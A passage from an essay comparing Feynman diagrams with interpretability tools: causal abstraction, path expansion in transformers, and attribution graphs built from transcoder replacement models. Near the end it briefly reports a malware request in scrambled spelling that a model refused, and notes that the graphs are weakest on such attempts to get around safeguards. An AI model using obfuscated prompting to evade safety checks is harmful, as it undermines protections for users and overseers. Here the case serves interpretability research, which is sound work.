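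These replies work, but they reduce what we can learn from the diagrams. The two scattering diagrams show the same particles going in and coming out, and both contain a photon line. They differ on whether the original electron survived, so on Forgione's account we learn nothing about that. He also says we can infer that the electron and positron interacted by exchanging a virtual photon, but this requires treating the internal line as standing for something, which his own definition rules out. It would be more consistent to infer only that they interacted electromagnetically.

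### A map of what could happen

Weingarten starts from how physicists use the diagrams when they are not calculating. She cites textbooks that introduce the diagrams before the rules, and the ATLAS paper on the search for a heavy boson. The paper's caption calls the three drawings "example" diagrams, which implies that others could have been used instead.

Weingarten concludes that physicists use the whole set of diagrams for a process as a model, together with the drawing rules and background physics such as conservation laws. Each diagram is an idealisation, meaning that it distorts its target, and in her view this distortion is what makes the model useful. One can usually undo an idealisation step by step. For example, a student who has calculated how a block slides down a frictionless slope can then add friction. But if we take the virtual particles out of a Feynman diagram, we are left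 with a black circle and the outer lines, which show only what goes in and what comes out.

The model is useful for answering what-if questions. Weingarten's main example is the decay of a Higgs boson into a Z boson and a photon. A student who wonders which particles could be involved in between can draw diagrams that the rules allow and find that they could be W bosons or fermions, the family that includes electrons and quarks. A more experienced physicist could draw more complicated diagrams to find out whether the process might involve more internal lines. Weingarten calls the result modal understanding, a grasp of what is possible. She does not call it an explanation, because an explanation has to be true and no experiment can show that a collision happened the way a diagram shows.

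She compares these questions with asking how the planets would move if gravity had a different strength. That question supposes a change in the world, and its answer is about the world. But when a student asks what would happen with a W boson in between instead of a fermion, the double-slit argument implies that there was no definite fact about which particle was in between to change. The student learns only which lines the Standard Model permits. This is worth knowing, since the rules could have been different and experiments have tested them. But the phrase "possible ways for an interaction to transpire" would lead a reader to expect more, because it suggests that one of the ways is the actual one.

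### Can the diagrams do without the series?

Weingarten wants to separate the diagrams from the calculation because most objections to the diagrams come from their use in the calculation. If nobody adds up the diagrams and squares the sum, interference between them is no longer a problem for the reader.

The separation is incomplete, as she partly admits when she writes in a footnote that only perturbation theory provides several diagrams for one process. The ATLAS caption describes its examples as "lowest-order", a term that comes from the perturbation series. Physicists usually show these diagrams because they are the simplest and normally contribute the most, and they need the series to know that.

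The drawings can also mislead someone who ignores the sum. For example, quantum electrodynamics forbids two photons from colliding and turning into three, yet one can draw the process. Photon lines never meet directly, so the drawing attaches five of them to a closed loop of electron line, two coming in and three going out. It obeys the rule for vertices, and energy and momentum can balance. But every such drawing has a partner in which the arrows on the loop run the other way, and the two amplitudes are equal and opposite, so they cancel exactly. This result is known as Furry's theorem.

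This matters because Weingarten requires that her model never lead us to a false conclusion about its target. She could reply that a process that never happens is not a target, but the student cannot tell from the drawings that it never happens. A better reply is to add the symmetry between particles and antiparticles to the background physics, which her model allows. This symmetry excludes the process without any calculation. The example still shows that the drawing rules and the conservation of energy and momentum are not enough. Physicists can use the diagrams without calculating anything, but their reasons for trusting them come from the same theory that supplies the series.

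### Causal abstraction

Everything inside a neural network can be inspected, but there is so much of it that the network is hard to understand. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes such a network.

They treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from the values of others. The network's variables are its activations, of which there may be millions, while the algorithm may have only a handful of variables.

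An *alignment* connects the two. It assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable in the algorithm, without any overlap between groups, and it includes a function that translates the activity of each group into a value of the corresponding variable. It ignores any activations that belong to no group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always lead to the same result:

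- Change the activity of a group in the network, let the network run, and translate the outcome into the terms of the algorithm.
- Translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and let the algorithm run.

In symbols, the condition is

τ(Lᵢ) = H_ω(i)

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is the change and ω(i) is its translation. The function τ translates the state of the whole network.

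Researchers still have to decide which changes to try. An arbitrary change might put the network into a state that no input would produce, and the algorithm makes no predictions about such states. Geiger and colleagues therefore favour *interchange interventions*, a form of patching in which researchers copy a group's activity from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). They make the same swap in the algorithm, and its output is an exact prediction of what the network should answer.

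### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the result somewhere, and then adds z:

S = x + y, output = S + z

If the base is (1, 2, 3), the normal output is 6. If the source is (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Putting this value into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

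An output of 12 would be weak evidence, though, because the swap would also give 12 if the network had stored y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (10 + 2) instead. With the same base of (1, 2, 3), a source of (7, 5, 4) would give a different output for each hypothesis.

| What the chosen location carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x alone | 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 |
| x + y | 12 + 3 = 15 |
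| y + z | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| x + z | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| x + y + z | 16 |

If the output is 10, the hypothesis about x + y is wrong for this location, even though the network adds perfectly. If it is 15, the hypothesis has passed one test, and researchers try other pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy*, a common measure of faithfulness, is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

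A location could pass every test even if it carried x and y separately instead of their sum. The result would still be 15, because replacing both numbers has the same effect as replacing their sum. To find out whether the addition has already happened, researchers also need to test whether they can replace x without replacing y.

Swapping neuron values between inputs can distinguish algorithms that agree on every input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One neuron calculates x − y, or zero if that is negative, and another does the same for y − x. A third calculates x + y, and the output is half the total of all three. For 7 and 4, the neurons give 3, 0 and 11, and half of 14 is 7. The output therefore depends on the size of the difference between the numbers, which the first two neurons calculate. Geiger and colleagues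 present a simpler algorithm, which checks which number is larger and then outputs that one, as an abstraction of this network, but it does not meet their own definition. Suppose we keep the inputs 7 and 4 but overwrite the first two neurons with their values for 1 and 9, which are 0 and 8. Under the simpler algorithm, the second number would now be treated as larger, so the output should be 4. The network gives half of 19, or 9.5.

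*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar case with true-or-false inputs. Its example network is right on all four possible inputs but matches the proposed algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%).

### When the fit is only partial

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the adding example on a real network. They trained GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. For each hypothesis and layer, they searched for a set of directions in the network's activity on which swaps would agree with the algorithm as often as possible.

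Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet combined them. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers was only partly accurate, but it did better than the hypotheses about the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. Only the hypothesis that a location carries the sum of all three numbers was perfectly accurate in every layer. It passed even in the early layers, where the network had not added anything, because any location with enough information about the whole input will pass.

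A hypothesis with no content can therefore easily get perfect accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and strength, where a stronger hypothesis makes a claim about the intermediate steps for more of the inputs. They also ask whether the algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading if, say, 70% of swaps succeed.

They propose using different algorithms for different inputs and making no claim about any remaining inputs. They tested this on a logic task with 64 inputs, such as working out whether "not (not X and Y)" is true. No single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs without errors, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. Some improvement was to be expected, however, because they sorted the inputs by how well the swaps had turned out. Unless the inputs in a group have something else in common, such as a large first number, the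 combined account lists where each algorithm works but does not explain why the network would switch between them.

The method has also revealed clear differences between networks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The better one was right about 88% of the time, and its internal activity partly matched an algorithm based on the logic of words like "every" and "no". The other was right only 46% of the time, and its activity did not match the algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used interchange interventions to study how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and concluded that it uses ordinary base-10 addition.

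Causal abstraction also clarifies what a missing arrow means. In the adding algorithm, no arrow runs from z to S. The network may still have connections from z to the location of S, and activity there may correlate with z. The missing arrow implies only that any information about z at that location doesn't affect the output when researchers swap it.

Researchers make a weaker claim when they identify a circuit by ablation than when they say a network implements the adding algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation result corresponds to an algorithm with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the rest of the network is disabled. If the behaviour survives with the rest disabled, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour, but this does not establish what any part of the circuit calculates. Wang and colleagues needed further evidence about what some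 heads in GPT-2 small attend to and copy to label them Name Movers.

### Possibilities and testable claims

Causal abstraction was not developed with Feynman diagrams in mind, so comparing it with Weingarten's account is only an analogy. Both allow a simple figure to represent a complicated system while leaving most of it out, but they differ in what they require of the figure's intermediate parts.

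Weingarten does not require the internal lines to match parts of the process, because she finds nothing definite there for them to match. One could match them to "the interaction" in general, but the black circle would represent that equally well. Causal abstraction, by contrast, requires a match for every intermediate variable. If S had no location in the network, the adding algorithm would still give the right totals, but it would describe addition rather than the network.

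Her diagrams also don't specify which possibility occurs. An algorithm for GPT-2 small describes what one network does with particular inputs, and a single swap that produces the wrong output counts against it. The combined accounts of Pîslar and colleagues are closest to her model, since they contain several ways of reaching the same answer. But they also specify which way applies to each input, and swaps can show that this is wrong.

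The two kinds of figure also simplify in different ways. Researchers can undo an abstraction of a network by splitting its groups and restoring the activations it left out, until they have the whole network again. At each stage they can check how much the fit improves. Adding more Feynman diagrams usually improves the predicted cross-section, up to a point, but it does not fill in missing details of the event that the first diagram seemed to show.

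Causal abstraction is more literal than it first appears. If an algorithm passed every test, its variables would correspond to groups of activations and its arrows to real effects, much as the dots on a subway map correspond to stations. A literal reading would then be correct, even though the figure left out nearly everything. The middle position is an alternative for networks only when the fit is partial, as it was in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. Even then, researchers can find out which inputs the figure fails on. But they have to search for the alignment, and a flexible enough search can align many different algorithms with the same network.

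## Do the separate paths in a figure correspond to steps that occur?

Feynman diagrams and circuit diagrams both split a total into contributions. A physicist adds up the amplitudes of many diagrams, and an interpretability researcher adds up the effects of many paths from the prompt to the answer. The double-slit argument is a strong reason not to treat a single contribution as something that happened in the collision. If the argument applied fully to networks, a path in a circuit diagram would be only a term in a formula. How far it applies depends on where the paths come from.

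### Multiplying out a network

Elhage and colleagues introduced interpretability researchers to path expansion, which rewrites a transformer as a sum of paths. They say that much of the mathematics was already known and that their contribution was to use it for interpretability. They do not compare their paths with Feynman diagrams, so the comparison here is only an analogy.

A stack of two layers that handles a single number is enough to show the method. The input is 1. Layer one adds 2 times whatever it reads to the running sum, and layer two adds −0.5 times whatever it reads. So layer one reads 1 and writes 2, which brings the sum to 3. Layer two reads 3 and writes −1.5, and the output is 1.5. In one line:

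output = (1 − 0.5) × (1 + 2) × input

Each bracket represents a layer, and the 1 inside it represents the running sum that passes through unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each path through the layers.

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Straight through | 1 |
| Through layer one only | 2 |
| Through layer two only | −0.5 |
| Through layer one, then layer two | −1 |

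The four paths add up to 1.5. They also give the correct output if someone deletes layer one's write. The paths that contribute 2 and −1 go through layer one, so removing them leaves 0.5. Running the stack gives the same answer, because layer two then reads 1 and writes −0.5.

A real transformer is not linear in this way, even without its MLPs, because its attention patterns depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and forcing the heads to use the recorded patterns on the second. If we also ignore the rescaling of vectors, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and we can multiply out the layers as in the example.

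For a model with a single layer of attention heads, the expansion has one direct path plus one path for each head. The direct path can only reflect which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A head's path involves three tokens: the one the head attends to, the current one, and the next one it makes more likely. Reading these paths can reveal odd mistakes. Suppose a head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and what it copies from "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The same head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind, so the paths are informative about how a network behaves, whether or not they correspond to separate steps.

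The number of paths grows quickly with depth. At each layer, a path either skips the layer or goes through one of its heads. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, which gives 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, even without counting the MLPs.

### Which of these numbers the machine produces

A complete record of what the two-layer stack does would contain five values: the input of 1, layer one's write of 2, the running sum of 3, layer two's write of −1.5 and the output of 1.5. It would not include the contributions −0.5 and −1. Layer two reads the number 3, and it is impossible to tell from that number alone that 1 came from the input and 2 from layer one. Layer two does write −1.5, but we get the split into −0.5 and −1 by asking what it would have written in response to each part alone.

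Elhage and colleagues describe a path through several heads as "an implicit term that only exists if you expand out the equations". They nevertheless found a way to measure these terms in groups, sorted by the number of heads in each path. Their procedure takes three runs in the two-layer example.

| Run | What the layers add to the sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, but one saves what they would have added: 2 and −0.5 | 1 |
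| 2 | The saved 2 and −0.5; layer two now reads 3, so one saves −1.5 for it | 2.5 |
| 3 | The saved 2 and −1.5 | 1.5 |

The differences between the runs show that the path through no layer contributes 1, the two paths through one layer contribute 1.5, and the path through both contributes −1. But isolating the −1 requires putting the machine into a state it never reaches by itself, in which layer two reads 3 and adds −0.5. When Elhage and colleagues applied the procedure to a small model with two layers of heads, the paths through two heads made little difference to its performance. They suspect that such paths matter more in larger models.

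Machines with different steps can also have the same path expansion. One could build a stack whose second layer receives the 1 and the 2 separately, stores −0.5 and −1, and then adds them. All four contributions would be events in that machine, but its table of paths would be the same.

The same point applies to a notation that physicists use for other purposes. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, draws the path expansion of a transformer with a method that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971. A shape with legs represents an array of numbers, and joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Joining the list (1, 2) to the list (3, 4), for example, gives 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. Taylor explains that the joins in a large drawing can be done in any order with the same result, although some orders take vastly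 more work, so the drawing determines the result of a calculation but not the sequence of steps.

In practice, networks compute in a different sequence from the one the paths suggest. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the path through one head corresponds to a table with 2.5 billion entries, which lists how much each token promotes each other token. Elhage and colleagues compute such tables to study a head, but the network never does, because a few smaller multiplications have the same effect. Researchers often have to reconstruct even the separate output of one head, because ordinary code stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which yields only the total of their outputs.

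The two-layer example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its running sum is a single number. A transformer's stream has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and different layers can write in different directions. If the input and layer one used separate directions, layer two might also respond to them in separate directions, and a researcher could read the two responses off its output. A path's share therefore exists as a separate quantity for some paths but not others, and researchers can check which.

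### Layers with a threshold

The problem is worse when a layer is nonlinear. Suppose layer two instead adds max(0, r − 2), where r is the running sum, so that it adds nothing unless r is above 2. With an input of 1, layer one still brings the sum to 3, so layer two adds 1 and the output is 4.

We can expand this stack into paths by freezing the gate. The running sum r is above 2 on this input, so we treat layer two as if it always added r − 2. The paths are then 1 and 2, another 1 and 2 through layer two, and a constant −2, which add up to 4, the correct output. But if we delete layer one's write, the frozen version gives 1 + (1 − 2) = 0. In the real network, r is now 1, so the gate closes, layer two adds nothing, and the output is 1. A set of paths can therefore add up exactly to the output and still give the wrong output when some of them are removed.

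It also becomes unclear how much of layer two's output to attribute to each path. Layer two added 1 in response to a sum of 3, with 1 coming from the input and 2 from layer one. It would have added nothing if it had received only the 1 or only the 2. Similarly, two amplitudes can together produce a surplus that can't be attributed to either one.

*The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed writing an entire transformer, including the MLPs, as a sum over paths. Joseph Miller replied that this is incorrect because a non-linear layer's output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input, and the post now has a note that its mathematics was wrong. Miller added that one can still list every path through the network, as long as one doesn't claim that the output is their sum. Another comment pointed out that when two paths overlap, ablating one may change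 the value that the other computes.

Attribution graphs avoid the worst of this. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation (the rescaling of vectors), but not the features' thresholds. In the example, layer two would be a feature with incoming arrows of 1 and 2 that needs a total above 2 to become active. If we delete layer one's write, the total falls to 1, the feature switches off, and the local replacement model correctly gives 1. Treating the arrows as fixed shares and subtracting them gives the wrong answer, 0. Readers of a published graph can easily make this mistake because the drawing usually doesn't show how close each feature is to its threshold.

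Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve that is correct at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The frozen gate in the example is similar. If layer one writes 1.5 instead of 2, the running sum is 2.5, and the frozen version and the real network both give 3. Their outputs differ only when the change is large enough to close the gate.

Freezing attention has a more serious effect, because it can leave out a step that does occur. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, and the induction head uses this information to determine where to attend. When a researcher freezes the attention patterns, no path to the logits includes this contribution from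 the earlier head, although the induction head cannot work without it. Elhage and colleagues therefore expand the attention scores as a separate sum. They also stress that their result about paths through two heads does not cover this kind of dependence.

### Amplitudes compared with activity

Suppose two Feynman diagrams for the same reaction have amplitudes of 3 and −2, in units where only relative rates matter. The amplitudes add to 1, and squaring gives a rate of 1. If some collisions followed one diagram and the rest followed the other, the rates would be 9 and 4, for a total of 13. A measured rate of 1 rules this out. Passon uses this difference to argue that a single term in the sum does not refer to a physical process.

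Suppose that two attention heads add 3 and −2 to the same logit. The total is again 1, but the network does not square it. Both heads wrote their numbers in the same run, and the −2 cancelled most of the 3. It would make no sense to propose that the network used one head on some runs and the other head on the rest, so the figure of 13 does not arise.

The main differences are as follows.

| | Feynman diagrams | Paths through a network |
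|---|---|---|
| What one adds up | Amplitudes | Contributions to a logit or to a feature's input |
| What happens to the sum | Squaring gives a probability | No squaring; the network exponentiates and rescales the logits to get probabilities |
| What happens in a single case | No single term describes it | All the paths act on every run |
| How many terms there are | Infinitely many, and the series usually diverges | A finite number, and with attention fixed the sum is exact for the linear parts |
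| Access to the middle | Detecting which way an event happened changes the outcome | Researchers can read the activity without changing the output, and can also overwrite it |

Network paths and Feynman diagrams are still alike in that their contributions can cancel, and a single contribution can be larger than the total. In the linear example, the path through layer one alone contributes 2 to an output of 1.5, or 133%. Neither this kind of percentage nor a Feynman diagram's percentage contribution to a cross-section measures how often the path or process occurs.

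The last row of the table matters most. The stripes disappear if physicists put a detector at one slit to find out which way each electron went, but recording layer one's write doesn't change the network's output, which is still 1.5. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation. They argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are opaque.

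The superposition argument in physics supports the conclusions that we cannot divide the result among the terms and that no single term describes what happened. Thresholds create a similar problem for dividing the result in networks. But we can know what happened in a network, because every layer ran and we can inspect the values it wrote. Someone who reads a circuit diagram literally can therefore still claim that the components did something on this run. The claim that the network computed each path's contribution separately goes further, and in the linear example it is false for two of the four paths.

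### Feynman diagrams for random networks

Some theorists of deep learning use Feynman diagrams in the strict sense, with rules that translate each drawing into a term in a calculation. These diagrams have a different subject from circuit diagrams. Developers usually set a network's weights at random before training, and the theorists study how such networks behave on average across all the possible random weights.

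Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, treat the diagrams as a tool for calculating averages under the bell curve. It is the same method of pairing that turned the average of x⁴ into figures of eight. A small network without thresholds is enough to show it. It has n hidden neurons, and for an input x its output is

f = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x / √n

where all the weights u and v are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. To find the average of f⁴, one has to pair up four v's and four u's. There are three ways to pair the v's and three ways to pair the u's, so there are nine combinations. In three of them the v's and the u's pair up in the same way, which leaves two neurons to choose freely and gives n² terms. In the other six, all four factors must come from the same neuron, which gives n terms. After dividing by n²:

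average of f⁴ = (3 + 6/n) x⁴

If f itself followed a bell curve, the answer would be 3x⁴. The 6/n corrects for the limited number of neurons, and with 100 of them it is only 0.06. In *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (2023), infinitely wide networks correspond to particles that do not interact, and the corrections for finite width correspond to weak interactions.

The method makes testable predictions. Dyer and Gur-Ari conjectured an upper limit on how large such averages can be as the network's width, n, increases, and they proved it for some kinds of network. They tested it on networks with 128 to 8,192 neurons per layer, using 1,000 random initialisations at each width. For one quantity, the limit is proportional to n⁻¹, and the measured exponents were −0.98, −1.03 and −1.01 for three types of network. For another quantity, the limit is also proportional to n⁻¹, but the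 measured exponent was −2.01 for two of the three types, which is consistent with the conjecture because the averages can shrink faster than the limit.

More recently, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, gave rules for calculating corrections to the neural tangent kernel, a quantity that governs how a network's outputs change during training when the steps are small. Their first-order corrections match the averages over sampled networks once the layers have about 20 neurons or more. *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories* (August 2026) extends this research and interprets the diagrams with loops as statistical fluctuations in the ensemble of networks.

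These diagrams work well for their purpose, but they do not show what a trained network does with a prompt, such as how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John". A line in the example joins two occurrences of a random weight inside an average. In a trained network every weight has one definite value, so there are no random weights to pair. Some of the calculations cover training, but they still average over random starting points.

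### Arrows that contain many paths

A single arrow in an attribution graph usually represents a sum over paths, because its weight includes every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. An arrow with a weight of 1 might represent one path that contributes 1, or two that contribute 3 and −2. The graph looks the same in both cases, but disabling a head on one of the paths would have very different effects.

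The number of steps on a path also depends on how researchers choose the nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a path of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read. But in the longer graph, features for Copenhagen also activated a feature for Denmark, and features for the two then reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works. So even if both graphs correctly show that the answer depends on Copenhagen, we cannot tell how many steps the network took by counting the arrows.

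Some apparent connections do not correspond to any step. The virtual weight between two features is the same for every prompt, so one could use these weights to draw a general map of the network. But two features with a large virtual weight may never be active at the same time, and then the connection probably has no effect. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They caution that a larger sample might have included cases in which they were active together. A general map resembles Weingarten's set of possible processes, except that researchers can check which ones ever occur.

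An attribution graph for a single prompt avoids these unused connections because it includes only active features, but its longer paths may not correspond to steps that occur. Ameisen and colleagues warn that experiments on a single arrow are a weak test. If an experimenter suppresses a feature and keeps the attention patterns fixed, the features it points to directly are almost bound to respond as the graph predicts, because the arrow and the experiment use the same fixed weights. A stronger test measures the effects further along the path. If A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely, then suppressing A should also weaken C and make the word less likely.

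Ameisen and colleagues' example of the National Digital Analytics Group, which the model abbreviates to "DAG", shows how to test for an intermediate step. According to the graph, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through later features, in layer 13 and beyond, that promote parts of the acronym, such as "DA". When the researchers suppress a feature, they hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at values calculated in advance, so no further effects can arise inside that range. The later features can still respond if the range ends before layer 13, but not if it covers them, in which case suppressing "Analytics" should affect the answer less. The researchers expected this pattern and attribute the weaker effect to the blocked response. This kind of test gives evidence about whether the intermediate step occurs in the original network, and physicists have no equivalent test for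 the photon line in the muon diagram. It does not show how closely the replacement model matches the original over many layers, and that match gets worse with distance.

### Readable activity can still be misread

One could reply that access to a network's activity settles less than it seems to. Interpretability researchers can observe the middle of a computation, as physicists can't with a collision, but they see only numbers, which don't by themselves show what they represent. In the two-layer example, we can see that layer two wrote −1.5, but not whether this corrects layer one's work, is half of some quantity with its sign reversed, or is a by-product of training that serves no purpose.

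Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with one of the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature stood for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", but from examples of text in which it was active, they first concluded that it stood for sums ending in 5. The two descriptions are easy to confuse because 6 + 9 ends in 5 and the texts naturally continued with a 5. But 7 + 8 also ends in 5, and the feature would not respond to it. The correct description places the feature earlier on the path, as a step toward the result rather than the result itself.

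The reply is correct about labels, and anyone who reads a path as a story ("the model looks up 6 + 9, then says 5") relies on them. But the reply does not bring back the problem from physics, because the feature was active on that prompt and suppressing it changed the answer, whatever the researchers called it. They could also discover the mistake, because they could test the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of cases for ordinary text, and Ameisen and colleagues expect wrong labels to be a worse problem there, for example with the dozens of slightly different features that are active when a model refuses a request.

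## Does the figure describe the network or a stand-in for it?

Researchers compute attribution graphs in a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the network's MLPs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a graph explains the substitute, and explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful to it. It compares the substitute to a model organism. A drug that works in mice may also work in people, but it has to be tested in people too. Interpretability researchers are well placed to test the substitute because they can run the same experiment on both networks and compare them layer by layer.

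*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also objects that researchers call a transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original's, although different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The objection applies to some widely quoted numbers but not to the standard set by Ameisen and colleagues, who call a replacement model mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to disturbances as the original does.

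### The replacement model on its own

Ameisen and colleagues first ran the replacement model without corrections, with the transcoder supplying every MLP's output and attention working as usual. They tested it on short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only cases in which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement for their 18-layer research model chose the same top token as the original in 50% of these cases.

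A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives this figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile. Because of the selection, it is not a rate for ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the two numbers are not comparable because it used its own set of prompts. The paper concludes from the high agreement that a poor transcoder can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model. That goes too far, since a transcoder can give the right outputs and still miss the mechanism.

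Ameisen and colleagues also found that their largest transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs with an average error of about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured this while giving every transcoder layer the original network's activity as input. When the replacement model runs on its own, later layers receive the approximations of earlier ones. These approximations differ from the transcoder's training inputs, and the errors build up.

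Others have observed the same problem. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier worked almost as well when transcoders replaced only its last few MLPs, but got worse when they replaced the MLPs in all layers for every part of the image. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders with and without an extra term that helps later layers use their outputs. Without the term, the reconstruction error stayed very low, but the output probabilities moved further from the original model's when the transcoders replaced some layers. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network can use the reconstruction.

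### Why an exact match proves little

The graphs themselves come from the local replacement model, whose error terms make it match the original model exactly on one prompt. The match is exact even if a transcoder is useless. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, which is 3 on this prompt, so it outputs 6. A good transcoder multiplies the input by 1.9 and gives 5.7, so its error term is 0.3. A useless transcoder always gives 1, so its error term is 5.

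| | Input 3 (the prompt) | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 6 | 8 |
| Good transcoder plus 0.3 | 6 | 7.9 |
| Useless transcoder plus 5 | 6 | 6 |

All three agree on the prompt, and only a change of input reveals which transcoder has captured the doubling.

A small error term is better evidence, but it isn't proof. The MLP might respond to a signal A while another signal, B, has the same value as A throughout the training texts. A transcoder that reads B instead would match the MLP perfectly on those texts and need no error term. The graph would then contain an arrow from B, although changing B in the original network would not affect the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error in training might have learned a fundamentally different function. They hope to make this less likely by training on varied text and requiring a match at every layer.

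### Disturbing both models

To find out whether the mechanisms match, researchers have to change something and compare the consequences. The correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual effects comes from such a test, in which Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts and removed each feature over its own layer and the next two. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no real effect.

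The test is lenient in two ways. It compares only the sizes of effects, so it would not detect an arrow with the wrong sign. It also freezes the original network's attention patterns, as the graph does, which makes some of the direct effects almost certain to agree.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way at a single token, for example by changing an early feature. They measured the effect in each model by subtracting the undisturbed activity from the disturbed activity. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared difference between the effects was about 0.4, where 0 would be a perfect match.

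Over the following layers, the effects in the two models gradually diverge further in direction, and their sizes can become very different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling causes this. When a disturbance makes a vector longer, the original network rescales it by a new factor, but the replacement model keeps the old one.

Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors but did slightly worse on the direction of effects, and worse on their size. Making a transcoder bigger therefore reduces the error it is trained to minimize without bringing its mechanism closer to the original network's, at least by this measure. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions "may be mechanistically accurate at a very coarse level". The results support individual arrows between nearby layers much better than they support an explanation that follows a long path, unless someone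 has tested that path separately.

### What the graph leaves out

A graph can also mislead by omission, and the most serious omission concerns attention. As in the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice cases, a graph can trace an answer to the right place in the prompt without showing why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

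The gap can also make part of the prompt look irrelevant. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show. Their experiments would not reveal this effect either, because they keep the attention patterns fixed while changing features.

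Error nodes also leave part of the computation unexplained. In one representative graph, for a sentence that ends in "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt. The rest starts at error nodes, and nobody can trace it back any further. When the graph uses a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traces back to the prompt.

In some graphs, error nodes cover the part a researcher would want to see. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. If so, the graphs are least informative for unusual inputs, including attempts to get around a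 model's safeguards.

Features that stay off can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but a graph for that prompt leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works if one already suspects what is missing, but a graph doesn't show which of the millions of features that are off to look for.

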